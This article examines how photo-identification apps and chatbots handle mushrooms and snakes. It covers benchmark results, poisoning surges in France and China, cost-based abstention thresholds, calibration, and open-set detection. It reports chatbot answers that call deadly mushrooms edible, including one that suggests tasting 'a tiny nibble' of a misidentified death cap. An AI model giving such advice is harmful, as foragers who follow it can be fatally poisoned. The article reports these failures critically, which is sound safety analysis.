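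Quesma, a software company, set a harder task in 2026. It used 1,040 photos of 55 European mushroom species from a Danish citizen science collection, with expert-verified labels and DNA sequencing for some specimens. The prompt asked for the five most likely Latin names, in order, and nothing else. In a follow-up, Quesma gave these results for newer models and some already in wide use:

| Model | First name correct | Correct name among the five |
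|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 47% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30% | 49% |

These models are better than the ones Jiang and colleagues tested, but they scored lower, which gives some idea of how much four-choice questions raise scores. The photos are public, so some models may have seen them in training and could do even worse on new photos.

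Most of the mistakes were harmless, such as confusing one edible bolete with another, but others were classic errors that kill foragers. The models named the death cap correctly 46% of the time and called it an edible species 17% of the time. They identified the fool's funnel, a small white mushroom that grows in grass, as an edible species in 49% of cases and correctly in only 30%. They recognised the fatal dapperling 5% of the time. Telling them the photo came from Denmark didn't help. Unlike the country filter in Bolon and colleagues' snake model, a hint doesn't stop a chatbot from naming a foreign species.

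Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, the most accurate models in the first round, named an edible species for about 12% of photos of poisonous species. Qwen3.8 27B did so for more than a third. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low rate of such errors, which Quesma attributes to how often it declined to guess. It behaved like the second app in the earlier example, and is the clearest sign in any of these tests that a general chatbot will sometimes abstain even when told to give names. Its error rate on the photos it did answer would help show whether abstaining made it safer.

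How often users get dangerous advice depends on the share of poisonous mushrooms among those they photograph, as well as on the model's 12% error rate on poisonous species. The test used roughly equal numbers of photos per species, and over a third of the species were poisonous. If only two in every 100 mushrooms that people photograph are poisonous, the same model would give a dangerous answer for about one photo in 400. Many people use these products, and at that rate a million photos would yield 2,400 dangerous answers.

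One species in the test, the yellow knight, was on both Quesma's edible list and its deadly list. People eat it in some countries, but it has killed people in others, so a model can name it correctly and still give the wrong advice about eating it.

### A wrong name with a warning attached

Users don't normally ask a chatbot for a list of Latin names, so Quesma also uploaded photos of poisonous mushrooms with the plain question "What mushroom is that?" and let the models answer freely. The company picked the published examples by hand, so they can't be used to estimate error rates, but they show what a user would read.

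Three of the photos received a total of 25 answers. Eighteen identified the mushroom as an edible species. Seventeen of those also included a warning not to eat it based on a photo, while the other described it as a shiitake and gave no warning. Four answers included the correct species, and three gave only a genus, the group a species belongs to.

One answer that Quesma classified as "genus only" was an abstention. The photo showed fool's funnels in a lawn. The model's reply was that it couldn't identify the mushroom with confidence. The reply also listed the dangerous possibilities, included questions about smell, spore colour and the base of the stem, and suggested a local mycological society. This response was close to ideal, but a scoring scheme based on names has no category for abstention.

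Another answer shows that a warning can do little to offset unsafe advice. The photo showed a death cap that slugs had partly eaten. The model misidentified it as a brittlegill, a group with many edible members, and suggested tasting "a tiny nibble" and spitting it out. The answer ended with advice not to eat the mushroom based on a photo.

千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026) describes a similar informal trial in China. The testers gave one mushroom photo to several AI tools. Some replied that it was poisonous, some gave a genus and some explained how to identify it, and all added safety advice.

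Chatbots therefore often give safety advice but rarely abstain. A warning that appears under every answer, right or wrong, gives no information about that particular mushroom. A user who has seen it under ten correct identifications has little reason to take it more seriously the eleventh time. Abstention can alert the user to a problem with a particular photo because it happens only on some photos.

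### The French autumn of 2026

The Bordeaux poison centre recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region in October 2026, compared with 74 in October 2025, according to Leduc. The French health safety agency Anses counted nearly 500 cases nationally in September and more than 200 in early October. *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) reports a total of 700 from September to 21 October.

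*Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that French specialists in poisoning surveillance suspect AI is behind the rise. Magali Labadie, who heads the Bordeaux centre, wants people to stop using recognition software to check their harvest. Leduc's article attributes the tripling directly to the apps, but it doesn't report how many of the 211 patients had used one.

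Doctors who talk to these patients may well hear about apps often, and their suspicion of apps deserves some weight. The 2023 study in Victoria began because the centre there had observed more poisonings after people used apps to identify mushrooms. But frequent reports of app use don't show that apps increase the risk of poisoning. If half of all foragers now check their mushrooms with an app, about half of poisoned foragers will have done so even if the app makes no difference to their risk.

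It is also hard to explain a tripling by apps alone. Suppose a share $u$ of foragers switched to apps between the two autumns, which multiplied their risk by $r$, and everything else stayed the same. Total cases would then be multiplied by $(1-u) + ur$. The actual factor was 2.85. To produce that increase, the risk to those who switched would have to be 4.7 times what it was before if half of all foragers had switched, or 8.4 times if a quarter had.

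Coucke-Haddad (2025), in *Hausse des intoxications avec les champignons*, was already reporting a rise in poisonings in September 2025 and blaming recognition apps, while allowing for other explanations. So the 74 cases in October 2025 also come from a season when people were using apps.

The obvious alternative explanation is a heavy mushroom season. When mushrooms are plentiful, more people pick and eat them, so poisonings rise even if foragers are as careful as before. Three times as many meals, at the same risk per meal, would account for the whole increase. A late season in 2025 or an early one in 2026 would also distort a comparison between two Octobers. Leduc gives no figure for the size of either harvest, so we cannot subtract its effect. Apps and a good season can also increase poisonings together, since an app may encourage beginners who would otherwise have stayed at home to go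 picking in a good year.

AI could also have raised the count without misidentifying any mushrooms, by prompting more people to call poison centres. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that thousands of people made anxious by AI search answers have been calling French poison centres since the summer. *À cause de l'IA, les centres antipoison sont saturés* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports that activity at some centres has doubled since Google's AI Overviews arrived in France. If some of those callers had eaten a mushroom and felt slightly unwell, this year's figures may include them when last year's would not have.

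*Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation* (Claypool) cites figures showing that US poison centres recorded 133,700 mushroom poisonings between 1999 and 2019. About 700 caused significant harm and 52 people died. If the French cases were similar, most of the 211 patients recovered without lasting damage.

A poison centre could settle much of this by asking every mushroom patient which tool they used, what result it gave and whether they ate the mushroom because of it, then asking foragers who didn't fall ill the same questions. Until then, apps probably contributed to some of the French cases, but nobody knows how many.

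### A family in Guizhou

In July 2026, a family of three in Guizhou, south-west China, fell ill after eating wild mushrooms that an AI tool had labelled "non-poisonous". *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张, 2026) doesn't name the tool or the mushroom. This may be the same family whose nine-year-old son spent eight days in intensive care, since the details match. The order of events at least fits the claim that a wrong answer caused the poisoning, whereas the French totals can't show that for any patient.

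The experts interviewed about the case describe details that photos miss. A deadly species of *Amanita* resembles a white termite mushroom, a prized edible. The *Amanita* has a ring on its stem and a sac at its base, while the termite mushroom has no ring and a long root reaching into a termite nest. Much of this is missing from a photo taken from above or of a mushroom cut off at ground level. Another poisonous species looks like an oyster mushroom but glows in the dark, which a daytime photo won't show.

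It isn't certain what the family would have done without the tool. The same experts had to debunk several folk tests, including the belief that garlic or silver changes colour in a pot of poisonous mushrooms. An app that is right half the time clearly makes things worse for people who would otherwise leave the mushrooms in the forest, but it might not for people who would otherwise rely on these tests.

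A correct danger signal can also prevent a poisoning, and poison centres' statistics don't include such cases. 新华网's *大“申”说辟谣* (2026) describes a woman in Hong Kong who noticed an unfamiliar little crab in a dish of fried seafood. An AI tool identified it as a highly poisonous species, so she threw the whole dish away, which would have wasted only a meal if the tool had been wrong.

### What the makers promise and what they warn about

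iNaturalist, Seek and Pl@ntNet exist mainly to help people record and learn about nature. On iNaturalist a community of users helps to identify each sighting, and Seek, its sister app, adds game-like features. Other users can correct a wrong name a day or a month later. Some of the platform's users are careful about evidence: one Californian fungi project, which Quesma quotes, asks for at least three photos of each mushroom, showing it where it grows, its cap, and its stem and gills. The researchers behind the six-app plant test also credit these apps with an important role in getting people interested in nature. Their objection is to users who assume that the name is always right, especially where a plant may be toxic.

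Some companies market their apps for the riskier use. In Apple's App Store, the developer of Picture Mushroom promises that the app will track a user's foraging sites, recommend seasonal mushrooms nearby and show "what kind of mushrooms to pick and where to find them". Picture Mushroom was the most accurate of the three apps in the Victorian study, and it recognised 44% of the poisonous specimens.

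French apps mix the same two messages. *Risques d'intoxication liés à la consommation de champignons et applications d'identification mycologique* (Hazard, 2023), a pharmacy thesis that tested apps in the field in the 2021 and 2022 seasons, reproduces the screens of an app called Champignouf. They include four warning messages and a harvest calendar. Users can also enter details that a photo may not show, such as whether the mushroom grows on wood, what the underside of the cap looks like and whether the stem has a ring. These details can improve an identification, but only if the user enters them correctly.

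Hosemann and colleagues found that snake apps, too, often carry a liability disclaimer. A disclaimer protects the developer whether or not anyone reads it. An error rate would help users more, but none of the AI snake apps in the review had published details of any evaluation. Most relied on confidence scores they calculated themselves, with no outside check that a score of 90% meant being right 90% of the time. Claypool, research director at the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that a one-time disclaimer isn't enough and that companies should test and disclose their error rates.

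Anses advises against eating any mushroom identified with a smartphone recognition app, because the risk of error is high. Dimitrova and colleagues endorse this warning and add that someone who already feels ill may decide from the app's answer that the mushroom was harmless and put off calling a doctor, a danger that accuracy tests don't measure. Patients poisoned by death caps can seem to recover while their liver is failing, so that delay could matter as much as the original mistake.

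## How sure should a tool be before it calls an animal harmless?

Most of the tools in these tests named something for nearly every photo. The simplest rule for when a tool should withhold a name is a minimum confidence. For example, the tool could show the top name if the model's confidence in it is at least 80%, and otherwise show no name.

In 1970, Chow worked out where to set that minimum when every mistake is equally bad. Let a wrong name cost 1 and an abstention cost $c$, some fraction of that. If the top species has probability $p$, naming it costs $1-p$ on average, because that is how often the name will be wrong. Under Chow's rule, the tool abstains when

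$$1 - p \ge c, \quad \text{which means} \quad p \le 1 - c$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a penalty for abstaining of $c = 0.2$, where the tool answers only if it is more than 80% sure. The exact figure above 80% doesn't matter, since the tool gives the same answer at 88% as at 96%. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty can vary from case to case, which suits snakebite because some patients have a harder journey to hospital than others.

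### When some mistakes are worse

With equal costs, mistaking a krait for a wolf snake is no worse than mistaking one wolf snake for another. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the more general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If $C(a,i)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ when the true species is $i$, then

$$\text{expected cost of } a = \sum_i p_i \, C(a,i)$$

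This can mean acting on the less likely possibility. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Abstaining is another action with its own cost. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states Chow's rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering reaches the cost of abstaining.

Take a health worker who can either release a bitten patient or keep them for observation. Suppose that releasing an envenomed patient costs 1,000 units, releasing a patient with a harmless bite costs nothing, and observation costs 5. These figures are invented. If the probability of a dangerous snake is $d$, and every dangerous snake injects venom, release costs $1000d$ on average. That is cheaper than observation only if

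$$d < \frac{5}{1000} = 0.5\%$$

A model that assigns a 97% probability to "harmless" leaves a 3% chance that the snake is dangerous. Releasing the patient would then have an expected loss of 30 units, compared with 5 for observation, so the tool must refer the patient. Even at 99%, the expected loss from release is twice that from observation.

The example assigns observation a cost of 5 units whatever the snake turns out to be, because a night in hospital uses a bed whether a cobra or a rat snake bit the patient. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives a slightly different formula that counts this cost only for false alarms, which makes the threshold 5/1005, or 0.498%. The difference is trivial here, but Elkan warns that people often make mistakes by measuring costs from different baselines.

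Dry bites, in which the snake injects no venom, change the result a little more. If half of the bites from dangerous snakes are dry, wrongly releasing a patient causes 500 units of harm on average, and the threshold rises to 1%. The tool must still refer the patient when the model gives a 97% probability that the snake is harmless, because the remaining 3% is above the threshold.

A recent Indian model illustrates how demanding these thresholds are. In *Development of a deep learning based framework for classification of Indian venomous snakes*, Manna, Wagle and colleagues (2026) trained four networks to classify snakes in photos as venomous or non-venomous. Patients or their relatives had taken many of the photos with phones. The best network recognised all 107 non-venomous snakes in the test but labelled seven of the 107 venomous ones non-venomous, for an accuracy of 96.7%.

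Suppose 1,000 bitten patients send photos, and non-venomous snakes caused 70% of the bites, as India's health ministry estimates. At the same error rates, the network would clear all 700 patients with non-venomous bites and about 20 of the 300 with venomous bites. So 2.7% of the cleared patients would have a venomous bite. Releasing all the cleared patients would cost almost 20,000 units, and observing them would cost 3,600.

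In the system Manna and colleagues describe, an expert confirms or overrides each answer, and they don't suggest releasing patients based on the network's output alone. The network could also use a stricter threshold for calling a snake non-venomous. As Elkan points out, a model that picks the likelier of two labels in effect uses a threshold of 50%. This network ranks a random venomous photo above a random non-venomous one about 99.5% of the time, so a stricter threshold would probably catch some of the seven missed snakes while adding a few false alarms.

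### When the hospital is far away

Now suppose referral for observation carries a loss of 50 units instead of 5, because the family must hire a vehicle and lose several days' wages. The threshold becomes 50/1000, or 5%. For the photo with a 3% chance of danger, the expected loss from release is still 30 units, but the loss from referral is now 50, so the rule favours staying at home.

The family with the hardest journey would therefore get the riskiest advice. If 100 such families followed it, about three would be at home with a dangerous bite. This follows from the harm assigned to each error, but it's also a reason to reconsider those values, because distance makes a wrong release worse too. A patient who lives near the hospital can come back when their eyelids start to droop, while one who lives five hours away may stop breathing on the road. The threshold depends only on the ratio between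 the harm of a wrong release and the harm of an unnecessary journey, so if distance makes a wrong release ten times as harmful, the threshold drops back to 0.5%.

A health service can also reduce the 50 by paying for transport or by arranging for someone nearby, if available, to examine the patient. That lowers the threshold, so more people get seen. Improving the model would not have the same effect.

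### Adding up the danger

In the release decision, $d$ is the total probability of all the dangerous species. Here are three possible photos, with $c = 0.2$ for Chow's rule and costs of 1,000 and 5 for the other:

| Model's probabilities | Chance of danger | Chow's rule for species names | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmless wolf snakes, 50% and 49.8%; krait, 0.2% | 0.2% | Abstain | "Harmless" |
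| Wolf snake, 97%; krait, cobra and viper, 1% each | 3% | "Wolf snake" | Refer |
| Cobra, 55%; krait, 45% | 100% | Abstain | Refer as dangerous |

The model can't identify which species of wolf snake is in the first photo, but wolf snakes are harmless, so abstaining would send someone to hospital unnecessarily. The second photo is more worrying, because a tool that used only the top name would confidently give the wrong advice. For the third photo, answering only "I don't know" would withhold the fact that the snake is dangerous. The doctor may not need to know the species, because India's standard antivenom covers both candidates.

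Adding up probabilities has a drawback when a model covers the whole world. If 300 dangerous species each get a meaningless 0.01%, the total is 3%, and the tool refers everybody. *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023* (Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues, 2023) notes that only about 125 of the world's roughly 4,000 snake species live in any one place. A country filter like the one in Bolon and colleagues' model removes most of these meaningless probabilities.

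### Does 97% mean 97%?

This arithmetic assumes the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 97% of the time when it gives a probability of 97%. A developer can check this by grouping test photos by the model's confidence and counting how many answers in each group are right. If only 90 of every 100 answers at 97% are right, the model is overconfident, as neural networks often are. A tool can be accurate overall and still fail this check. Manna and colleagues show their system correctly labelling an Indian rock python non-venomous with 96.53% confidence. But they report accuracy and not calibration, so it isn't clear how often the system is right at that level of confidence.

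Temperature scaling is a simple repair. It divides every raw score by the same number $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The developer takes labelled photos that the model hasn't trained on and picks the $T$ that makes their true labels most probable. Changing $T$ doesn't reorder the species for a given photo, so the top name and the accuracy stay the same.

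The decision can change, though. Suppose a harmless snake scores 6 and a krait scores 0. Softmax gives the krait a probability of 0.25%, which is under the 0.5% threshold, so the patient goes home. If checking shows the model is overconfident and $T$ should be 1.5, the scores become 4 and 0 and the krait's probability rises to 1.8%. The expected loss from release rises from 2.5 units to 18, so the patient stays.

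A single confidence threshold can't correct for a model that is overconfident about wolf snakes and underconfident about pythons. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule, which applies one threshold to every class, no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. For snakes, that could mean requiring more confidence for "wolf snake", which has a deadly look-alike, than for "python".

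Confirming that a tool meets a threshold as low as 0.5% also takes a lot of photos. If a tool calls 100 snakes harmless and none turns out to be dangerous, the true share of dangerous snakes among those it calls harmless could still be about 3%. It would have to call about 600 snakes harmless without a mistake to give 95% confidence that the share was below 0.5%.

### What each referral buys

Raising the required confidence lowers both the number of errors and the answer rate, and a developer can plot one against the other. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bite photos, the model's top guess is always a harmless species, but 40 of the snakes are dangerous. The tool refers the riskiest photos first and calls the rest harmless. The last two columns give the total penalty, counting 1,000 units for each dangerous snake the tool misses and either 5 or 50 for each referral.

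| Answer rate | Dangerous snakes called harmless | Error rate among answers | Total cost, referral at 5 | Total cost, referral at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 4.0% | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% | 10,500 | 15,000 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 14,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2% | 3,500 | 26,000 |
| 0% | 0 | – | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The first 100 referrals catch 30 dangerous snakes, the next 100 catch six, and the next 300 catch only three. Chow proved that returns diminish like this under his rule. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, the slope of the curve at any point equals the threshold there. The tool should keep referring photos until the next one's risk is too low to justify a referral.

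An average error rate can therefore mislead. At an answer rate of 80%, the error rate among the answers is 0.5%, which meets the threshold for the lower referral cost. But that average combines 500 very safe photos with 300 that each carry a 1% risk, and referring those 300 as well saves 1,500 units. When the referral cost is 50, the tool should answer those 300 photos.

*RealBirdID* (2026) draws a related curve for bird photos. It raises a threshold on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the species. At each step, it compares how many unanswerable photos and how many answerable ones the model withholds an answer for. Entropy works for birdwatching but would be the wrong measure for snakebite. Of the two wolf snake photos described earlier, the safe one has higher entropy, so a tool using entropy would withhold its answer for that photo first and call the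 risky one harmless.

### What competitions charge for a dangerous mistake

SnakeCLEF is an annual competition in which teams submit models to identify snakes. In 2023 its organisers began to charge more for dangerous mistakes. The models covered 1,784 species, and the final test used unpublished photos of 3,765 snakes from India and four Central American countries. A correct name cost nothing. The penalties for wrong names were:

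| True species | Named as | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Another harmless species | 1 |
| Harmless | A venomous species | 2 |
| Venomous | Another venomous species | 2 |
| Venomous | A harmless species | 5 |

The organisers acknowledge that this is artificial. They pretended that a single antivenom works against every venomous snake and does a healthy person no serious harm, and they don't claim that the penalties match real risks. The penalties are lenient. Abstaining wasn't an option, so a model choosing between one harmless and one venomous species had to name one of them. The average penalty is $5d$ for naming the harmless one and $2(1-d)$ for naming the venomous one. The harmless name therefore has the lower average penalty whenever the chance of danger, $d$, is below 2/7, or about 29%, which is 57 times the 0.5% threshold.

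*Watch out Venomous Snake Species* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning team's method. For the last three of 15 rounds of training, the team switched to a weighted loss, a training score that penalises serious mistakes more heavily. After the model made its prediction, the program classified the snake as venomous if the model's confidence was fairly low and any of its top five species was venomous. On the public test photos, this added step raised the competition score from 91.98% to 93.65%. The team didn't report a separate figure for the weighted loss.

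The winning team scored 91.31% on the final test, ahead of the runner-up's 90.19%. It was worse at naming species, with a macro F1 of 53.58% compared with the runner-up's 61.39%. Macro F1 is an accuracy measure that counts rare species as much as common ones. It made up only one eleventh of the competition score, so the winner's lower result had little effect. The winner had 908 penalty points and the runner-up had 1,409. This advantage came entirely from India, and the runner-up did slightly better in Central America.

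Picek and colleagues suspect that the cautious step made the difference between the winner and the runner-up. But the runner-up scored higher on the public photos, 95.1% to 93.7%, when the winner was presumably already using that step. The organisers also think the runner-up's model performed poorly on neglected regions, which could explain much of the gap in India.

The top-five rule is also cruder than adding up the probabilities. A venomous species in fifth place with a 0.1% probability triggers it, as does one with 30%, while the rule may not trigger when the model assigns 97% to a harmless species. The team did not report how many false alarms the rule raised for harmless snakes.

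A model can be made more cautious without getting worse at naming species. *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024* (Picek, Hrúz and Durso, 2024) reports that every team in that year's competition, which kept the same penalties, found that adapting the training loss to the penalties improved its results. One team's version also improved F1. The 2024 test added 462 snakes from southern Africa, many of them photographed by people who wanted an identification. The best team averaged about 0.77 penalty points per snake both there (358 points in total) and in India (1,844 points for five times as many snakes).

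Mushroom benchmarks penalize dangerous errors far more heavily. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková et al., 2024), a collection of about 350,000 Danish mushroom records, sets a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible and 1 for calling an edible species poisonous. Confusing two edible species, or two poisonous ones, carries no penalty. This scoring suits a tool for deciding whether to eat a mushroom, but it would suit a hospital tool poorly, because poisoning by a death cap needs different treatment from poisoning by a mushroom that only upsets the stomach.

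The definition comes from FungiCLEF, the sister competition for fungi, which has several tasks with different cost functions, according to *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2023). In the 2024 edition, a team with higher accuracy than the top-ranked team had a worse safety score. Chiu, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning*, reached 79.0% accuracy on the public test, compared with 70.8% for the top-ranked team. But their average cost for confusing poisonous and edible species was 0.165, compared with 0.070 for the top-ranked team. At 100 units per dangerous error, that allows at most 17 such errors in every 10,000 photos for Chiu and colleagues and seven for the top-ranked team. In one of their own tests, Chiu and colleagues combined two models and got better accuracy than either, but a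 higher poisoning cost than the safer of the two.

Even a weight of 100 is low when someone is deciding whether to eat a mushroom. It lets a tool label a mushroom edible whenever the chance that it is poisonous is below about 1%. Someone who ate 50 wild mushroom meals, each with a 1% risk, would have a 40% chance of being poisoned at least once.

### Can anyone set the price?

Any tool that sometimes labels an animal harmless is weighing a life against smaller costs such as a bus fare, whether or not its developer thought about it. A tool that picks whichever of "harmless" and "dangerous" is more likely treats a missed dangerous snake as only twice as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital. Many people will object to making this comparison at all, but it is better to choose the ratio openly, and a rough one is enough. For the photo with a 3% chance of danger, releasing the patient makes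 sense only if missing a dangerous snake is less than about 33 times as bad as a night's observation. People who disagree about the value of a life can still agree that missing a dangerous snake is worse than that.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits how often the classifier may abstain instead of assigning costs to errors. A clinic with ten observation beds might find that easier to use. But the number of beds then determines how much risk the clinic accepts, so on a day with many high-risk patients, the eleventh is sent home with a risk that would have got them a bed the day before.

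People may stop listening to a tool that keeps answering "possibly venomous". In the example of 1,000 photos, lowering the answer rate from 80% to 50% increases the referrals from 200 to 500, but the number of dangerous snakes among them only rises from 36 to 39. If the extra warnings cut the share of people who go to hospital from 90% to 80%, the stricter tool gets 31 of the 39 patients with dangerous snakes to hospital, while the looser one gets 32 of 36 there. So a fairly small loss of trust would cancel the benefit. A developer should measure how quickly people lose trust in snake warnings before choosing a very low threshold.

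A specific warning such as "This could be a krait, which looks like a wolf snake" may give a person more reason to travel than "possibly venomous" does. The tool can also keep its strongest warning for photos where danger is likely.

A threshold is only as good as the probability it is applied to, and this is the hardest objection to answer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* warns that a fixed cost threshold can't guarantee an error rate when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. Even a model that is well calibrated on its test photos can be badly wrong about a species it has never seen or in a district with a different mix of snakes.

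A tool for foragers may never be able to justify calling a mushroom "edible". If eating a poisonous mushroom is 10,000 times as bad as missing a meal, the tool should call a mushroom edible only when the chance that it is poisonous is below 0.01%. To confirm that the tool meets that limit, a developer would need to check about 30,000 mushrooms it had called edible and find that none were poisonous. The tool can still usefully warn that a mushroom looks like a death cap.

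## How can a tool notice a species it was never trained on?

Thresholds based on the harm of each error work only if the model was trained on the true species. A model with no kraits in its training data divides all of its probability among other snakes, so adding up the probabilities of the dangerous species won't reveal a krait. The tool needs another way to detect that a photo shows a species outside its training data.

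Open-set recognition combines two jobs: naming the species in the training data, and reporting when a photo shows none of them. To see why the second job is hard, it helps to know what happens just before a network scores the species. The network reduces the photo to a list of several hundred numbers, called features, which work like coordinates on a map. Photos of one species tend to land close together. A closed-set classifier divides the entire map among its species, including huge areas where no training photo landed, and a photo that lands there still gets a name. Researchers call this danger open-space risk and express it as a share:

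$$\text{open-space risk} = \frac{\text{named area far from every training photo}}{\text{all named area}}$$

A developer could eliminate the risk of misidentifying an untrained species by having the tool name only photos that exactly match a training photo, but the tool would then reject nearly every new photo of the species it covers. Any useful detector has to accept some misidentifications and some rejected photos of covered species.

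### Five ways to measure familiarity

A detector turns each photo into a single number, and the tool withholds a name when that number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest number to use is the highest softmax probability, $\max_i p_i$, where a low value suggests an unknown species. The model already calculates these probabilities, so the check needs almost no extra computation. But softmax keeps only the differences between the raw scores, so a model never trained on cobras could identify one as a grass snake with a probability of 84.4%.

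Using the highest raw score, $\max_i z_i$, avoids that problem, because a photo that matches every species badly keeps its low scores. Energy is similar but combines the scores of all $K$ species:

$$E = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The sum in the brackets is the number that softmax divides by. High energy means that no species matched well.

Distance detectors ignore the scores and use the features. The developer averages the features of each species' training photos to get a centre $\mu_c$, then measures how far the new photo's features $f(x)$ are from the nearest centre:

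$$d(x) = \min_c \lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert$$

One variant measures the distance to the nearest single training photo instead.

OpenMax uses both distances and scores. For each species, the developer looks at the training photos that lie furthest from the centre and fits a curve to their distances. For a new photo, the curve gives a probability $w_c$ that the photo is too far out to belong to species $c$. OpenMax then moves that share of the species' raw score to an extra class, "unknown":

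$$\hat z_c = z_c(1 - w_c), \qquad \hat z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_c z_c w_c$$

Suppose the raw scores are 4, 2 and 1, and the values of $w_c$ are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The three species keep 0.8, 1 and 0.5, and "unknown" gets 4.7. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 94%. (The full method adjusts only the top few species and discounts the lower-ranked ones.)

### Two detectors, opposite answers

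The small model covers only the grass snake, the keelback and a rat snake. One version of the tool reports "unknown" if the model's highest probability is below 70%, and another if its highest raw score is below 0.

| Photo | Raw scores | Highest probability | Highest raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobra, not in the training data | −4, −6, −7 | 84.4%: known | −4: unknown |
| Grass snake that resembles a keelback | 4, 3.9, 1 | 51.2%: unknown | 4: known |

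The raw score gives the right answer for the cobra, but the probability does not. Probabilities have the reverse problem in the second photo, where the model covers the snake but can't separate it from a look-alike. A low probability can therefore just as easily mean that the snake is one of two species the model covers as that the model doesn't cover it.

Now suppose the tool gives scores of 4, 2 and 1 to a relative of the grass snake that it was never trained on, and a real grass snake could get the same scores. No formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two. If their features are also the same, distance can't distinguish them either.

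### From a test score to missed snakes

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the detector gives a higher novelty score to a random photo of an unknown species than to a random photo of a known one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

A working tool needs a threshold for flagging a species as unknown, but AUROC doesn't depend on one. Another common measure therefore fixes the detection rate, often at 95% of unknown species, and counts the false alarms, which are known species flagged as unknown.

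Suppose 1,000 people send snake photos and 100 of the snakes belong to species missing from the training data. The developer sets the threshold so that 5% of the 900 known snakes, or 45 photos, cause a false alarm. If the scores of known and unknown photos follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines how many unknown snakes pass as known:

| Unknown species in the original test | AUROC | Flagged, out of 100 | Passed as known |
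|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in the same genus as a known species | 68.0% | 16 | 84 |
| Insects in the same genus as a known species | 75.3% | 25 | 75 |
| Moths from the same region as the known ones | 95.8% | 79 | 21 |
| Insects and arachnids that aren't moths | 99.1% | 96 | 4 |

*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) reports the same-genus results, and *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the other two. The tests used different networks and training data, so the type of unknown species explains only part of the gap. Results for birds and moths are also only a rough guide to results for snakes.

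Tan and colleagues tested a detector on 197 moth photos from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, all of species missing from the training data, and measured its false alarms on photos of known species. When it caught 95% of the unknown moths, it also flagged 16.1% of the known ones. At those rates, a detector run on the 1,000 snake photos would miss five of the 100 unknown snakes and flag about 145 of the 900 known ones.

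If only ten of the 1,000 snakes were unknown, the same detector would flag nine or ten of them and 159 known ones, so about 94% of its alarms would be false. Each false alarm may send someone on an unnecessary journey, so the drawbacks of referral apply to this threshold too.

A developer can measure false alarms with photos of known species, but nobody can measure the detection rate for species that have no photos. The usual substitute is to leave some species out of training and then test the tool on them. For a snake tool, leaving out all the kraits would be a good test.

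### Why a shoe is easier to reject than a krait

Lang and colleagues trained networks on 745 bird species from iNaturalist, then tested them on photos of birds, other animals, plants and fungi that were missing from the training data. They found a pattern they call the "familiarity trap", in which unknown species were generally harder to detect the more closely they were related to a known one.

One explanation is that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A shoe has no scales or head, so it should score low for every snake species. A krait species missing from the training data has much the same bands, scales and head as the kraits the model was trained on, so it scores high as one of them.

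In one exception to the pattern, networks trained on birds or insects were worse at rejecting plants and fungi than at rejecting more closely related animals. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because plants often appeared in the background of the training photos. A snake model might therefore be less likely to reject a picture of an empty lawn than a picture of a shoe.

Many species have look-alikes. *CrypticBio* (Manolache, Schouten and Vanschoren, 2025) uses records of past misidentifications on iNaturalist to identify 52,000 groups of easily confused species, covering 67,000 species. A developer could use these groups to check whether any harmless species in a model has a dangerous look-alike that the model doesn't cover.

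The most thorough comparison of detectors on look-alikes uses moths. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 methods in three regions. In north-eastern North America, where the training data covered 2,497 species, the highest softmax probability gave an AUROC of 94.3% for insects and arachnids other than moths, 93.6% for Australian moths and 86.7% for local moths that the model wasn't trained on. The local moths were harder to detect because more of them shared a genus with a species in the training data, and they are also the ones a tool is most likely to encounter.

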